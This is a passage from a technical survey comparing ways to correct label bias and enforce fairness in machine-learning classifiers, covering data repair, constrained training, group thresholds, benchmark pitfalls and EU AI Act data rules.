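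They also give conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best rule, even when positives are missing. The formulas hold only if selection rates are calculated over the original population instead of the incomplete records, so this does not contradict Blum and Stangl's result. A lender could calculate such rates if it had kept every application form and lost only some of the outcomes.

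Repeated bias is harder to overcome. If the filter that keeps one in three of B's positives runs again on the remaining data, the equal opportunity constraint recovers the best rule only if B is less than 56% of the population. With further rounds, that threshold falls toward 50%.

### The closest biased version of fair labels

Blum and Stangl specify how the bias arises, while Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make an assumption about the labels it produces. They suppose that fair labels exist and that the people who recorded the labels tried to be accurate but were biased to some degree. The recorded labelling is then the closest to the fair one among all labellings with that degree of bias, measured by the average KL divergence from recorded to fair probabilities.

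This assumption determines the form of the correction. Let y be a person's fair probability of a positive label and ŷ the recorded one. For demographic parity, a bias of a given size acts like a fixed charge μ_g on every positive label in group g, so ŷ minimizes

ŷ ln(ŷ/y) + (1 − ŷ) ln[(1 − ŷ)/(1 − y)] + μ_g ŷ

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ŷ/(1 − ŷ) = e^(−μ_g) × y/(1 − y)

Bias therefore multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group, and multiplying the recorded odds by k_g = e^(μ_g) restores the fair odds. Weighting the training examples can do this without changing any labels. Each positive example in the group gets a weight of k_g/(1 + k_g), and each negative example gets a weight of 1/(1 + k_g). Jiang and Nachum prove that training with these weights is equivalent to training on the fair labels, except that the weights somewhat change the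 distribution of features. With enough data and a flexible enough learner, the predictions approach the fair probabilities.

The factors are unknown, so the algorithm finds them by repeated retraining, much as Zeng and colleagues' method finds its price. In the worked example, if the algorithm measures fairness on the predicted probabilities, k is 0.49 in group A and 2.90 in group B. Both groups then have a fair base rate of 38.4%. The most accurate rule on these supposedly fair labels still accepts every high scorer and nobody else.

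The weights also have the same form as Zeng and colleagues'. Zeng and colleagues take the records to be correct and accept that departing from them loses accuracy, whereas Jiang and Nachum count the same departure as a gain because they take the fair labels to be correct.

Jiang and Nagum tested the method on five benchmark data sets with four fairness measures each, and it had the smallest violation in 15 of the 20 cases. On Adult with demographic parity, it reduced the violation from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On a crime data set in which 30% of communities count as high-crime, the error under demographic parity rose from 12% to 30%, the same as labeling every community low-crime. These errors are disagreements with the recorded labels, so the benchmarks cannot show whether the method recovered the true ones.

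Another experiment did have known true labels. Jiang and Nachum took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, and changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". They then required the predictor to output "2" for 10% of images, the true rate of 2s.

| Training | Accuracy on the true labels |
|---|---|
| True labels | 97.9% |
| Biased labels, no correction | 88.2% |
| Biased labels, outputs adjusted after training | 89.8% |
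| Biased labels, constraint during training | 94.1% |
| Biased labels, Jiang and Nachum's weights | 96.2% |

### Testing the assumption

Sharma and Deshpande give formulas for how bias changes label probabilities, which can be used to check Jiang and Nachum's assumption against specific kinds of bias. If a share β₊ of the positives and a share β₋ of the negatives enter the data, everyone's odds are multiplied by β₊/β₋, which is the form the assumption implies.

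Multiplying the odds by a single factor cannot correct random mislabelling. If half of B's positives get a negative label, a person with a true probability of two thirds has a recorded probability of one third, and the odds fall to a quarter of their true value. For a true probability of one third, the odds fall only to two fifths of their true value. The factor that brings B's base rate back to 50% gives estimates of 61% and 39% instead of 67% and 33%. The decisions are still right in this case because both estimates are on the correct side of one half.

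The assumption also rules out mistakes about clear cases. If someone's true probability is 0 or 1, any bias in their label makes the KL divergence infinite. The MNIST experiment violates the assumption because a fifth of the 7s were labeled as 2s, though an image of a 7 has practically no chance of being a 2. The method still worked well, which is good evidence that it is robust to this particular violation. However, it was also given the correct rate of 2s, and nobody has the equivalent figure for creditworthiness.

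### Corruption without a pattern

All of these recovery results depend on the bias having a known form. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) ask in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* what a learner can guarantee if the corruption may take any form. In their model, each record is marked at random with probability α, and an adversary who knows the learning method may replace the marked records with any data.

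They construct two populations that differ only in some rare records, and two rules, each of which is both fairer and more accurate on one of the populations. The adversary uses the marked records to insert the opposite rare cases, after which both populations produce the same data. A learner cannot tell which population it faces, so it will choose wrongly at least half of the time on one of them. More data does not help. If p_B is the smaller group's share, the wrong choice increases the error by at least α/(1 − α) and the gap in selection rates by at least

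α / [2p_B(1 − p_B)(1 − α)]

unless α is so large that other limits apply. With 1% of records corrupted, the extra gap is 2 percentage points if B is 40% of the population and 11 points if it is 5%. The result holds for repaired data, constrained training and adjusted outputs alike. In another construction, the learner returns a rule with the best possible accuracy and an unnecessarily large gap, which would be hard to notice if nobody recorded group membership after deployment.

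These are worst cases for a learner restricted to two particular rules. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reply that randomized classifiers make the loss of accuracy much smaller. They let the learner follow an ordinary rule most of the time and otherwise toss a biased coin. Under demographic parity, the extra loss of accuracy is then only proportional to α, which is the best possible rate even without a fairness constraint. Under equal opportunity the loss grows with √α, and under equalized odds it can be large however small α is.

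This ranking differs from the one for missing positives. Equal opportunity was the most reliable constraint when bias affected positives at random, but an adversary can exploit it more easily than demographic parity because it depends on the small number of positives in B. The reply also concerns accuracy on the true population but fairness on the corrupted data. With α at 1% and the group sizes of the worked data, a rule with exact parity on the records could therefore still have a gap of about 4 points in the true population.

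### Repair with a causal model

A causal repair starts from an account of how group membership influenced the records. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, aim for an imaginary world in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features. If race is the protected attribute, for example, it cannot affect income in that world, though age still can.

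The user first draws a graph of which variables influence which. The repair then works through the variables that the protected attribute affects, including the label. For each variable, it finds a person's rank within the disadvantaged group, given the other variables that influence that variable, and substitutes the value at the same rank in the other group. Unlike Feldman and colleagues' rank-based repair, it accounts for the links between variables and also changes the labels.

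Leininger and colleagues tested two such repairs on simulated credit data, and also generated data from the fair world. As they tightened a parity penalty on models trained on the biased data, performance fell on biased test data but rose on both repaired and fair-world test data. The gap in selection rates was 1.8 points for models trained and tested on repaired data, compared with 17.5 on the biased data and 1.3 in the fair world.

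They then repaired 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The gap in predictions fell from 19 points to about 1. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predictors rank applicants (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.712 or 0.713.

The mortgage result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the repair also changed the test labels. The repaired labels are independent of race by construction, so a predictor that satisfies parity will tend to agree with them better whether or not they are correct. The simulation avoids this problem only because the researchers knew the correct causal graph. With real data, an omitted common cause or a misplaced arrow can leave some of the bias in place. Leininger and colleagues also treat every effect of race on approval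 as unjust, including effects through debt and loan size, though they acknowledge that others would allow some of these. Their repair therefore imposes the equal base rates that Blum and Stangl assume.

### One set of records, several possible truths

Zhang, Ying and Miao's *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) shows why such assumptions are unavoidable by counting the unknowns. Suppose the labels in the worked data are past admission decisions, and that each applicant deserved either acceptance or rejection. The two groups and two scores give four combinations, each with three unknowns: the share of applicants who deserved acceptance, the rate at which selectors rejected deserving applicants, and the rate at which they accepted undeserving ones. That makes 12 unknowns, but the records contain only four acceptance rates.

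Zhang and colleagues reduce the unknowns to four with three assumptions:

- people with the same features are equally deserving in both groups;
- selectors err only against B and in favour of A;
- some recorded variable helps predict who is deserving but does not affect the selectors' bias.

In the worked data, let the score be that variable. Bias then lowers B's acceptance rates by the same proportion at both scores, so the ratio between the rates for high and low scorers, 66.7% to 7.1%, is also the ratio between the deserving shares. In A, bias lowers the rejection rates in the same way, so their ratio, 25% to 87.5%, is also the ratio between the undeserving shares. Both ratios hold only if 73.7% of high scorers and 7.9% of low scorers are deserving in each group. This means the selectors wrongly rejected 9.5% of the deserving applicants in B and wrongly accepted 5% of the undeserving ones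 in A, about 26 mistakes in all.

The records pass every test that Zhang and colleagues derive from their assumptions, but this does not prove that the assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that Jiang and Nachum's assumption is enough to determine the true labels. It is enough for demographic parity, because the gap shrinks steadily as the correction increases and only one value of the correction removes it. The doubt is more serious for equal opportunity, which is defined in terms of the true labels.

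The table lists five accounts of the same 1,000 records. The last column gives the true accuracy of accepting all high scorers and nobody else.

| Account of the labels | True base rates, A and B | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All labels are correct | 50% and 25% | 82% |
| Two thirds of B's positives are missing | 50% and 50% | 81.7% |
| Jiang and Nachum's assumption | 38.4% and 38.4% | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues' assumptions | 47.4% and 27.6% | 83.3% |
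| 140 low scorers in B wrongly have negative labels | 50% and 60% | 68% |

In the first four cases, accepting the high scorers is the most accurate rule. In the last, also accepting everyone in B raises true accuracy to 72% but lowers agreement with the records to 58%. No method can identify the bias from these data alone, because every account produces the same data. Anyone who claims that a repair or constraint removes the bias is assuming that one of the accounts is true.

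Some recent work makes the missing knowledge explicit. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) has the user describe how unbiased values became biased, as a network of probabilities, and trains the predictor to correct for that bias. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies outcomes that exist only for selected people, such as repayment by approved borrowers, and calculates the range of accuracies compatible with the records. If 100 of the 1,000 labels in the worked example were missing and nothing were known about them, a rule's accuracy could be narrowed only to a range 10 percentage points wide, but its selection rates would still be known exactly.

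New evidence can narrow the possibilities. If an expert panel reassessed 50 randomly chosen low scorers in B with negative labels, it would find about 27 positives under the last account in the table and none under the first. This check would provide no information about people who never entered the records.

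## Experiments that compare the two approaches

In experiments, constraining the learner usually works better than repairing the data, though often by a small margin. Separate thresholds for each group, the simplest kind of post-processing, frequently match or beat both. Published results still conflict, mainly because researchers gave the predictors different inputs, tuned some methods more than others and measured disparity in different ways. Almost all the experiments also measured accuracy against recorded labels, so the doubts about biased labels in the previous section apply to their results.

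### Reweighting and relabelling against a constrained learner

Agarwal and colleagues compared their reductions method with Kamiran and Calders' reweighting and relabelling, and with Hardt and colleagues' post-processing. They used the Adult and COMPAS data sets, a law school data set for predicting who passes the bar exam, and Dutch census data for predicting who has a prestigious occupation. The data sets ranged from 7,918 to 60,420 records. The researchers trained logistic regression and boosted trees on a random three quarters of each data set and tested them on the rest. They included reweighting and relabelling only in the tests of demographic parity.

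Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch data, where the error rose most in relative terms. Reweighting lay on the frontier of the trade-off between error and disparity, but it often left substantial disparity. Relabelling frequently fell short of the frontier. The constrained learner generally matched or beat both methods, within statistical uncertainty.

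At the disparity it reached, then, reweighting lost no more accuracy than the constrained learner, but the user could not ask for less disparity. Reweighting has no setting to adjust, so it gives a single point, whereas Agarwal and colleagues obtained a whole curve by running their own method with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. They also note that their grid search for equalized odds can produce the same weights as reweighting. In the worked data, those weights are equivalent to adding 0.2 to the loss for accepting anyone from A, and subtracting 0.6 for accepting B's positives and 0.2 for accepting B's negatives. Reweighting is in effect a constrained learner whose adjustments to the loss are fixed in advance, by a formula that does not use the predictor's selection rates.

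All the predictors in this experiment received the protected attribute as an input. Agarwal and colleagues did this to make the comparison fair, because the post-processing method needs the attribute when it makes a decision. But Kamiran and Calders designed their repairs for predictors that don't use the attribute, and the experiment did not test the repairs with such predictors.

### Variation between data splits

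In *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018) compared one data repair, the feature repair by Feldman and colleagues, with three in-training methods: the prejudice remover, the covariance constraint by Zafar and colleagues, and an older method that fits a separate naive Bayes model to each group. They used the Adult data, German credit records, two versions of COMPAS and the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion. Because a single split into training and test records can give a misleading ranking of the methods, they repeated every test on ten random splits, each with two thirds of the records for training.

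No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on all the data sets, and each method's results varied widely between splits. On Adult with sex as the protected attribute, the covariance constraint arguably offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy, but its statistical rate varied so much that Friedler and colleagues thought it might be a less desirable choice. Feffer, Hirzel and colleagues also report in *Searching for Fairer Machine Learning Ensembles* that the effect of bias mitigation is often unstable across splits, and they combined several models to make it more stable.

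Friedler and colleagues interpret the variation as a sign that the methods are brittle, but some of the variation would occur even if the predictor never changed. In the worked data, the unconstrained rule has a true statistical rate of 0.5. If it were tested on random samples of 333 people, about a third of the data set, the observed rate would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 from sampling alone. A third of the firefighter data is only 39 people, so a few decisions can change the ranking of the methods.

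How researchers encode the data also affects the comparison. When Friedler and colleagues trained support vector machines on features repaired by Feldman and colleagues' method, accuracy was consistently higher if they first merged all non-white racial groups into one. They suggest that the repair preserves more information when each group is larger. In a study that merged the groups for one method but not another, this effect would look like a difference between the methods.

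### Group thresholds as a baseline

*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) is the largest comparison, covering 11,000 trained models and 11 evaluations on six data sets. The main experiments use 2018 census records to predict income, employment, commuting time, health insurance coverage and changes of address. The protected attribute is race, with four groups, and the fairness measure is equalized odds.

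Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors had distorted earlier comparisons. The first was comparing methods at different levels of disparity. On the worked data, a constrained learner that allows a 10-point gap gives 76% accuracy, and so do thresholds chosen for the same gap. Thresholds that enforce exact demographic parity give 73%, so comparing them with that learner makes the learner look 3 points better. Researchers often made this mismatched comparison because popular software offered thresholds only for exact equality. Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted violation of equalized odds.

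The second error is to start from models of different quality. If constrained boosted trees are compared with thresholds on logistic regression, the trees may win because they predict better. Cruz and Hardt correct for this by *unprocessing*, which takes a fair model and chooses the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, regardless of fairness. For example, the exact-parity solution from the reductions method accepts A's high scorers with 50% probability. Setting A's cutoff below 50% restores the unconstrained rule.

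For each data set, their procedure was as follows:

1. Train 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of learner and fairness method with 50 random settings each.
2. Unprocess all of them on validation records and select the most accurate one.
3. For that single model, find the best group thresholds for each permitted violation of equalized odds.
4. Compare the resulting curve with all 1,000 original models on separate test records.

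On every data set, the curve from one model matched or beat all 1,000 models, within 95% confidence intervals. Among the other methods used with boosted trees, those that act during training did best, particularly the reductions method and a version of boosting with built-in constraints. Cruz and Hardt describe the trade-offs of the data repairs as "lacklustre". One of the two repairs, which learns new representations of the features, could achieve high fairness but lost a lot of accuracy.

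The design gave the competing methods an advantage, since each could be run with 50 settings, while the thresholds were applied to only one model. But that could be any model, including one trained for fairness. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Two came from a data repair that removes correlations with race, and one came from the grid search. These methods had helped by producing more accurate scores, possibly because they used more computing time. Fitting boosted trees with the reductions method took about ten times as long as fitting them alone.

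The result is strong evidence about equalized odds on large tables of records, where it agrees with the theory that thresholds on a nearly Bayes-optimal model are nearly optimal. It is weaker evidence about the simplest data repairs, because Cruz and Hardt did not test reweighting or relabelling. They also did not test images or text.

Agarwal and colleagues found that thresholds sometimes produced more errors than their own method when the disparities were statistically indistinguishable. This may be partly because the methods were allowed to violate the fairness constraint by different amounts. The COMPAS test set had about 2,000 people, so even if the two groups were equally large, the margin of error for a gap in selection rates would be about 4 points. A constrained learner could leave a gap that large without the test detecting it. If each point of gap adds 0.3 points of accuracy, as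 in the worked data, a 4-point gap would add slightly more than 1 point of accuracy.

Thresholds can also fail when data are scarce or the disparity is already small. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied the threshold method from Fairlearn to eight evaluations, in areas including loans, school grades and health care. Thresholds reduced the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and data set where it was above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where it was below 5.

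All five failures at high disparity became improvements when Narla either excluded very small groups or chose the thresholds on records not used in training. Choosing thresholds on training records is risky because a flexible model is overconfident about them. Choosing thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies among positives and negatives, may also have contributed to the failures. A model that rarely accepts anyone automatically has a small gap, and thresholds that make it accept more people can enlarge that gap. The counts are also small, and two of the eight evaluations used the same law school records.

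### Decisions and scores

*ABCFair* compares four data repairs, five in-training methods and group thresholds, and shows that their ranking depends on whether the benchmark evaluates yes-or-no decisions or the scores behind them. In the detailed results, neural networks predict public health insurance coverage from more than a million census records, with sex, age and race as the protected attributes.

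The unconstrained network's scores had an area under the ROC curve of 0.812. A training penalty designed for scores kept the area at 0.812 at every fairness limit. The reductions method reached at most about 0.71 and group thresholds about 0.70, even when the limit allowed as much disparity as the unconstrained network had. These two methods output decisions, so they cannot rank one accepted applicant above another, which lowers their area under the curve.

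Thresholds did very well on decisions. The strictest limit that covered sex, age and race separately required every group's selection rate to be within 10% of the average. Thresholds met it with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the unconstrained network. The only other method that met it was the reductions method, with 49.6% accuracy. But the reductions method was only 72.3% accurate even when the limit was so loose that it hardly mattered. The constraint cannot have caused that loss, so the cause was probably the way the benchmark combined the method with its neural network.

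In the worked data, evaluating scores instead of decisions can reverse the conclusion. The table assumes that every predictor has access to group membership. The scores are estimated probabilities of a positive label, except in the last row, where they are acceptance probabilities. For group thresholds, the scores are the model's outputs before thresholding.

| Method | Accuracy of decisions | Gap in selection rates | Area under the ROC curve | Gap in average scores |
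|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 30 points | 0.844 | 25 points |
| Base-rate reweighting | 82% | 30 points | 0.814 | 10 points |
| Group thresholds | 73% | 0 | 0.844 | 25 points |
| Reductions method | 73% | 0 | 0.822 | 0 |

Reweighting removes more than half of the gap in scores but none of the gap in decisions, while thresholds achieve parity in decisions and leave the scores as unequal as before. Decisions matter if the predictor's output is final, and scores matter if a loan officer reads them and decides.

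Except for learned representations, the data repairs in *ABCFair* had difficulty reaching very low disparity. Learned representations met strict limits for several groups at once, but with an area under the curve of only 0.63. In-training methods were also better at improving measures they did not target. For example, the prejudice remover, which is designed for demographic parity, also achieved a good trade-off on equal opportunity.

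### Comparisons from 2026

More recent data repairs have narrowed the gap with in-training methods but not closed it. Sohn and colleagues compared their task-tailored repair with two in-training methods: the reductions method and a neural network with a penalty on the HGR correlation between its predictions and the group. On Adult and two census tasks, the in-training methods had slightly better trade-off curves. Sohn and colleagues expected this because a constrained learner optimizes its decision rule directly. Since they were testing their own repair, they had no incentive to exaggerate its disadvantage.

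The approaches ranked differently when the training data were synthetic. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) generated training records under *differential privacy*, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can influence the result. They then applied three data repairs, two in-training methods and three post-processing methods to Adult, COMPAS, income records from Utah and an artificial data set. They used three kinds of classifier, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds, and tested every predictor on real records.

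The reductions method kept accuracy close to that of a model with no fairness intervention, but reduced disparity only moderately. Its grid-search version had almost no consistent effect. Reweighting corrected more of the disparity, especially in selection rates, but lost more accuracy. Learned representations often brought the gaps close to zero but lost a lot of accuracy, and on COMPAS they sometimes left only one class of label, so training failed. Feldman and colleagues' feature repair made little difference. Angelozzi and Arcolezi think the uniform way they prepared the data may have violated the repair method's assumptions.

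The noise is a plausible explanation for the constrained learner's weak results. The learner satisfied the constraint on synthetic records, but that guarantee does not extend to the real people it was then applied to. Post-processing works at a later stage, and in the main experiments it also had an advantage because Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned it on real records that the other methods did not receive. When they repeated the experiment and tuned it on privacy-protected records instead, post-processing still had the best trade-offs. Tuning the in-training methods did not change the ranking of the three stages either.

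To summarize accuracy and disparity in one number, they measured each predictor's distance from an ideal one with no errors and no gap:

S = √( 0.5(1 − U)² + 0.5m² )

Here U is accuracy or the F1 score (which combines the share of accepted people who are positive with the share of positives who are accepted), and m is the gap in selection rates or in acceptance rates among positives. For each configuration, they compared the best method from each stage. Post-processing was closer to the ideal than data repair in 73% of cases, by 0.020 on average, and closer than in-training methods in 79%, by 0.029 on average. These averages imply that data repair was closer than in-training methods by about 0.01 on average.

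That small advantage for data repair depends on the equal weights in the formula. On the worked data, S is 0.247 for the unconstrained rule, 0.184 for the best rule with a 10-point gap and 0.191 for the best rule with exact parity. Each rule is the most accurate possible at its gap, so their ranking reflects how the formula weights accuracy against fairness. With a weight of 0.9 on accuracy and 0.1 on the gap, the unconstrained rule would score better than exact parity. Whether a method that corrects less bias but keeps more accuracy is better therefore depends on how much the user values each.

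The approaches can also be combined. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) describes tests of 60 combinations of interventions at different stages on four data sets. On aggregate, combinations were fairer but less accurate than single interventions, although adding another intervention did not always help. Some interventions harmed particular groups, especially the privileged one. Exact parity on the worked data is an extreme case of this harm, since it halves A's selection rate and leaves B's unchanged. A benchmark that measured only the gap between the two rates would count this as a complete success.

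### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The inputs available at the time of decision can matter more than the choice of method. On the worked data, knowing the group raises accuracy by 13 points under exact parity. Anyone who compared group thresholds with a group-blind constrained learner would wrongly attribute that gain to the method. In a fair comparison, either every predictor knows the group or none does. If none does, group thresholds have to be left out because they can't be applied without knowing the group.

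A comparison must also use the same fairness measure and the same permitted disparity for every method. Researchers use the same names for different calculations. For the unconstrained rule on the worked data, the gap between the groups is 30 points. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall selection rate, which gives a violation of 18 points. The formula in *ABCFair* gives 0.375, the largest relative difference from that rate, and Sohn and colleagues would add the relative differences for both groups and get 0.625. Numbers from different papers therefore need to be recalculated before they can go in one table.

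Comparing whole trade-off curves avoids an arbitrary choice of limit, but it can penalize methods that produce only one point. Sohn and colleagues score each method by the area its curve dominates, and reweighting came last, which they attribute to its having a single point. When this area is calculated from accuracy and the gap for the worked data, the whole frontier scores 0.81 and its exact-parity endpoint alone scores 0.73, although no predictor with exact parity is more accurate. A user could recover the rest of the frontier by applying the unconstrained rule to a random share of applicants and the exact-parity rule to the others. A benchmark should allow every method this mixture, or compare the single point with the other methods at the same disparity.

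Each method should have the same base learner, the same records and a similar amount of tuning. If one method reserves some records for choosing thresholds, the other methods should be able to use those records too. The researcher has to choose the settings on validation data, because the best of 50 test results will be partly luck. If repaired data will go to unknown recipients, the comparison should also include several downstream learners, since a result with one learner may not hold for another.

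The test set should consist of original, unrepaired records and be large enough to include sufficient records from the smallest group. Suppose a quarter of the data in the worked example is set aside for testing, giving 150 people from A and 100 from B. A predictor whose true selection rate is 30% in both groups would still show an average gap of 4.7 points, because of sampling error and because benchmarks usually ignore the gap's direction. Averaging signed gaps over more splits would remove this bias, but averaging their absolute values would not. Reducing the standard error of the gap to 1 point would take almost 9,000 test records. The problem is worse for equal opportunity because the test set contains only 25 positives from B.

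Older benchmarks often fail this requirement and have other defects. Cruz and Hardt excluded German credit because it has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973–75 and does not reliably record sex. They excluded COMPAS because of measurement bias and because some of its features leak information about the label. The 2026 benchmark by Angelozzi and Arcolezi still includes COMPAS, as well as Adult, which comes from the 1994 census. Newer data do not help much if they contain little disparity. In *ABCFair*, with only two groups, the unconstrained network's average score for each group differed from the overall average by less than 5%, which left little for a fairness method to correct.

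Larger test sets do not correct biased labels. In the school data in *ABCFair*, accuracy on less biased labels rose with fairness, but the data cover only 856 pupils. Narla cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, while data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%. Where no better labels exist, a comparison can show how closely each method reproduces the records at a given disparity, but not which one makes better decisions.

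Finally, a comparison needs simple baselines. Group thresholds are the obvious baseline if the predictor may use group membership. *ABCFair* also describes an earlier benchmark, Fairea, which changes a model's decisions at random to reduce disparity and treats the result as the worst acceptable trade-off. In the worked example, the best group-blind rule with a 10-point gap does no better than such a baseline, because it also rejects people at random. No data repair or training constraint could improve on that rule without more informative features.

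## Who can apply each approach: access to data, control of training and the law

The researchers in those experiments held the records, trained the predictors and tested the results. Elsewhere, different organizations often do these jobs. A statistics office publishes records for thousands of users, a software firm trains a model on data it bought, and an employer licenses a screening tool without seeing the data or the training code. Each can apply only the methods that act on what it controls.

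Data repair suits a publisher who cannot control how others later use the data. Calmon and colleagues point out that repair can be part of releasing data because it does not depend on the learning algorithm. Sohn and colleagues consider a data manager who cannot foresee which models recipients will train. The recipients may get fairer predictors without using fairness software, although most repairs do not guarantee this.

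The publisher also has to release the repaired data in a form that recipients can use. Some learners cannot use weights, so resampled records are a safer choice when the recipients are unknown. If the publisher balances the repayment labels in loan records, a recipient who uses the same file to predict income has no assurance that those predictions will be fair.

A training constraint requires the records, the group column and control of the training code, and it covers a single predictor. A lender that switches from logistic regression to boosted trees, or retrains on this year's applicants, has to impose the constraint again. A repair usually has to be redone when the records change, but not when the model changes. An employer that licenses a tool can neither repair its training data nor constrain its training, so the employer has to adjust the tool's outputs or persuade the vendor to retrain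 it.

### When each method needs the protected attribute

Every method needs the protected attribute at some stage, but not always when someone decides about an applicant.

| Method | To repair the data | To train the predictor | To decide about an applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, resampling or relabelling to equalize base rates | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum-entropy method | Yes | No | No |
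| Learned representations | Yes | No | No |
| Repair by Calmon and colleagues | Yes | Optional | Yes, to transform the features |
| Rank-based or optimal transport repair of features | Yes | No | Yes, to transform the features |
| Weights for a fair group-aware predictor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constraint, penalty or adversary in training | No repair | Yes | Optional |
| Group thresholds | No repair | Only to set the thresholds | Yes |

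Calmon and colleagues' method repairs historical data, but it also transforms the features of every future applicant, with probabilities that depend on the applicant's group. The predictor can therefore receive different records for two people whose original records were identical. This can happen even if the predictor isn't given the group, because the transformation has already used it.

Optimal transport repair comes close to using group thresholds. In the worked data, the repair and the group-blind rule together accept half of A's high scorers and all of B's, as the group-aware rule does under exact parity. The repair is also poorly suited to publishing data, because every recipient would need the transformation and each applicant's group.

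Rus, Yates and de Rijke, in *A Study of Pre-processing Fairness Intervention Methods for Ranking People*, tested repairs for recruiters who don't know candidates' groups when they rank them. They trained a ranking model on repaired versions of online biographies and of profiles from the job network XING, and measured the disadvantaged gender's share of the top ten. The share rose from 20% to between 22% and 27% on the biographies, depending on the repair, and from 30% to at most 32% on XING. A post-processing method that picks candidates by group reached 33% on the biographies and 38% on XING. Its target was one half, but it enforces that target only up to a statistical margin. One repair, which estimates how a candidate's data would look in another group, can't transform new candidates unless their group is known. Rus and colleagues therefore left the test candidates unrepaired for this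 method, and the share rose by only 2 points on each data set.

Repairing data requires a definition of fairness, just as constraining training does, because a repair needs a target, such as equal base rates or features independent of the protected attribute. Some researchers argue that a training constraint is harder to use in Europe because European law gives no exact minimum for fairness, but that problem also applies to a repair.

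### What an outsider can check

Anyone who receives a repaired data set with its group column can calculate the base rates. What else they can see depends on the repair. A reweighted file still shows that 300 people in A and 100 in B had positive labels, with the weights in a separate column. A relabelled file shows 240 and 160, but not that 120 labels have changed. An outsider also needs the original records to measure the distortion. Even a complete check of the data reveals little about the predictor.

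An outsider with access to the training procedure can see which fairness measure the developer constrained and how tightly, and can repeat the training if the records are available. The outsider can't tell from the code alone how much of the gap between groups remains, because a constraint on a proxy such as the covariance can leave most of it in place.

An outsider can test demographic parity using only the predictions and each person's group. With 600 decisions from group A, 400 from group B and a selection rate of 30% in both, the margin of error for the difference in rates is about 6 percentage points. Testing equal opportunity also requires the true outcomes.

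An outsider who can submit test applications can learn more by submitting ones that differ only in group. Under the group-aware rule with exact parity, the system would accept a high scorer from A about half the time and an otherwise identical one from B every time. The same test would reveal a feature repair that uses the group, if the applications pass through the whole system and not just the predictor. But if the decisions never change with the group, the outsider can't tell from the test whether the developer used repaired data, a constraint or ordinary training. Only the training records show that, which matters if the developer's purpose is in dispute.

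### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, harm fundamental rights or affect health and safety. They must then take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text of these data requirements as at 27 July 2026. High-risk uses include recruitment, access to education and assessing people's creditworthiness.

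The article names no fairness measure, numerical limit or method. Its wording is about data sets, so repairing the data fits it most directly. A training constraint could also count as a way to mitigate bias found in the data, but the text doesn't settle this. The article also requires data to be as free of errors as possible. Reweighting is easy to reconcile with that requirement, but relabelling is not if the label records a real outcome, such as a repaid loan.

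A provider usually needs to know which groups people belong to in order to examine and correct bias. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. Article 10(5) of the AI Act used to contain an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that paragraph with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The new exception also covers organizations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige these additional parties to look for bias.

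The processing must be strictly necessary, a limit that the EU's data protection authorities had asked legislators to keep, according to the National Law Review. The other conditions include the following:

- no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would do the job effectively;
- nobody outside the organization receives or gains access to the sensitive data;
- the organization deletes the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

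Because of the ban on sharing, publishers who rely on this exception can repair records by ethnic origin but can release them only without that column, so recipients can't use the file to measure selection rates by ethnicity or to train a constrained model. The duty to delete is a bigger problem for constrained training than for repair, because a lender that retrains next year will need the group data again. Article 4a doesn't specify when a bias counts as corrected in a system that its provider keeps retraining.

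In the EU, regulators can demand more access than an ordinary customer could. Article 74 gives the national authorities that enforce the Act full access to a high-risk system's documentation and data sets where their work requires it. They can also obtain the source code, but only on a reasoned request, if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that enforce equality law can request the information through those authorities. The Omnibus also requires third parties that supply models, tools, services, components or processes for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. This requirement doesn't mention data sets, so a company that buys repaired records would be wise to ask for a description of the repair.

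Article 4a already applies so that providers can prepare, but the Omnibus postponed the duties in Article 10 until 2 December 2027 for systems with uses such as recruitment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The two articles permit the use of data to correct bias, but they do not make group thresholds lawful. Separate equality laws determine whether an organization may treat two applicants differently because of their group.

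### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

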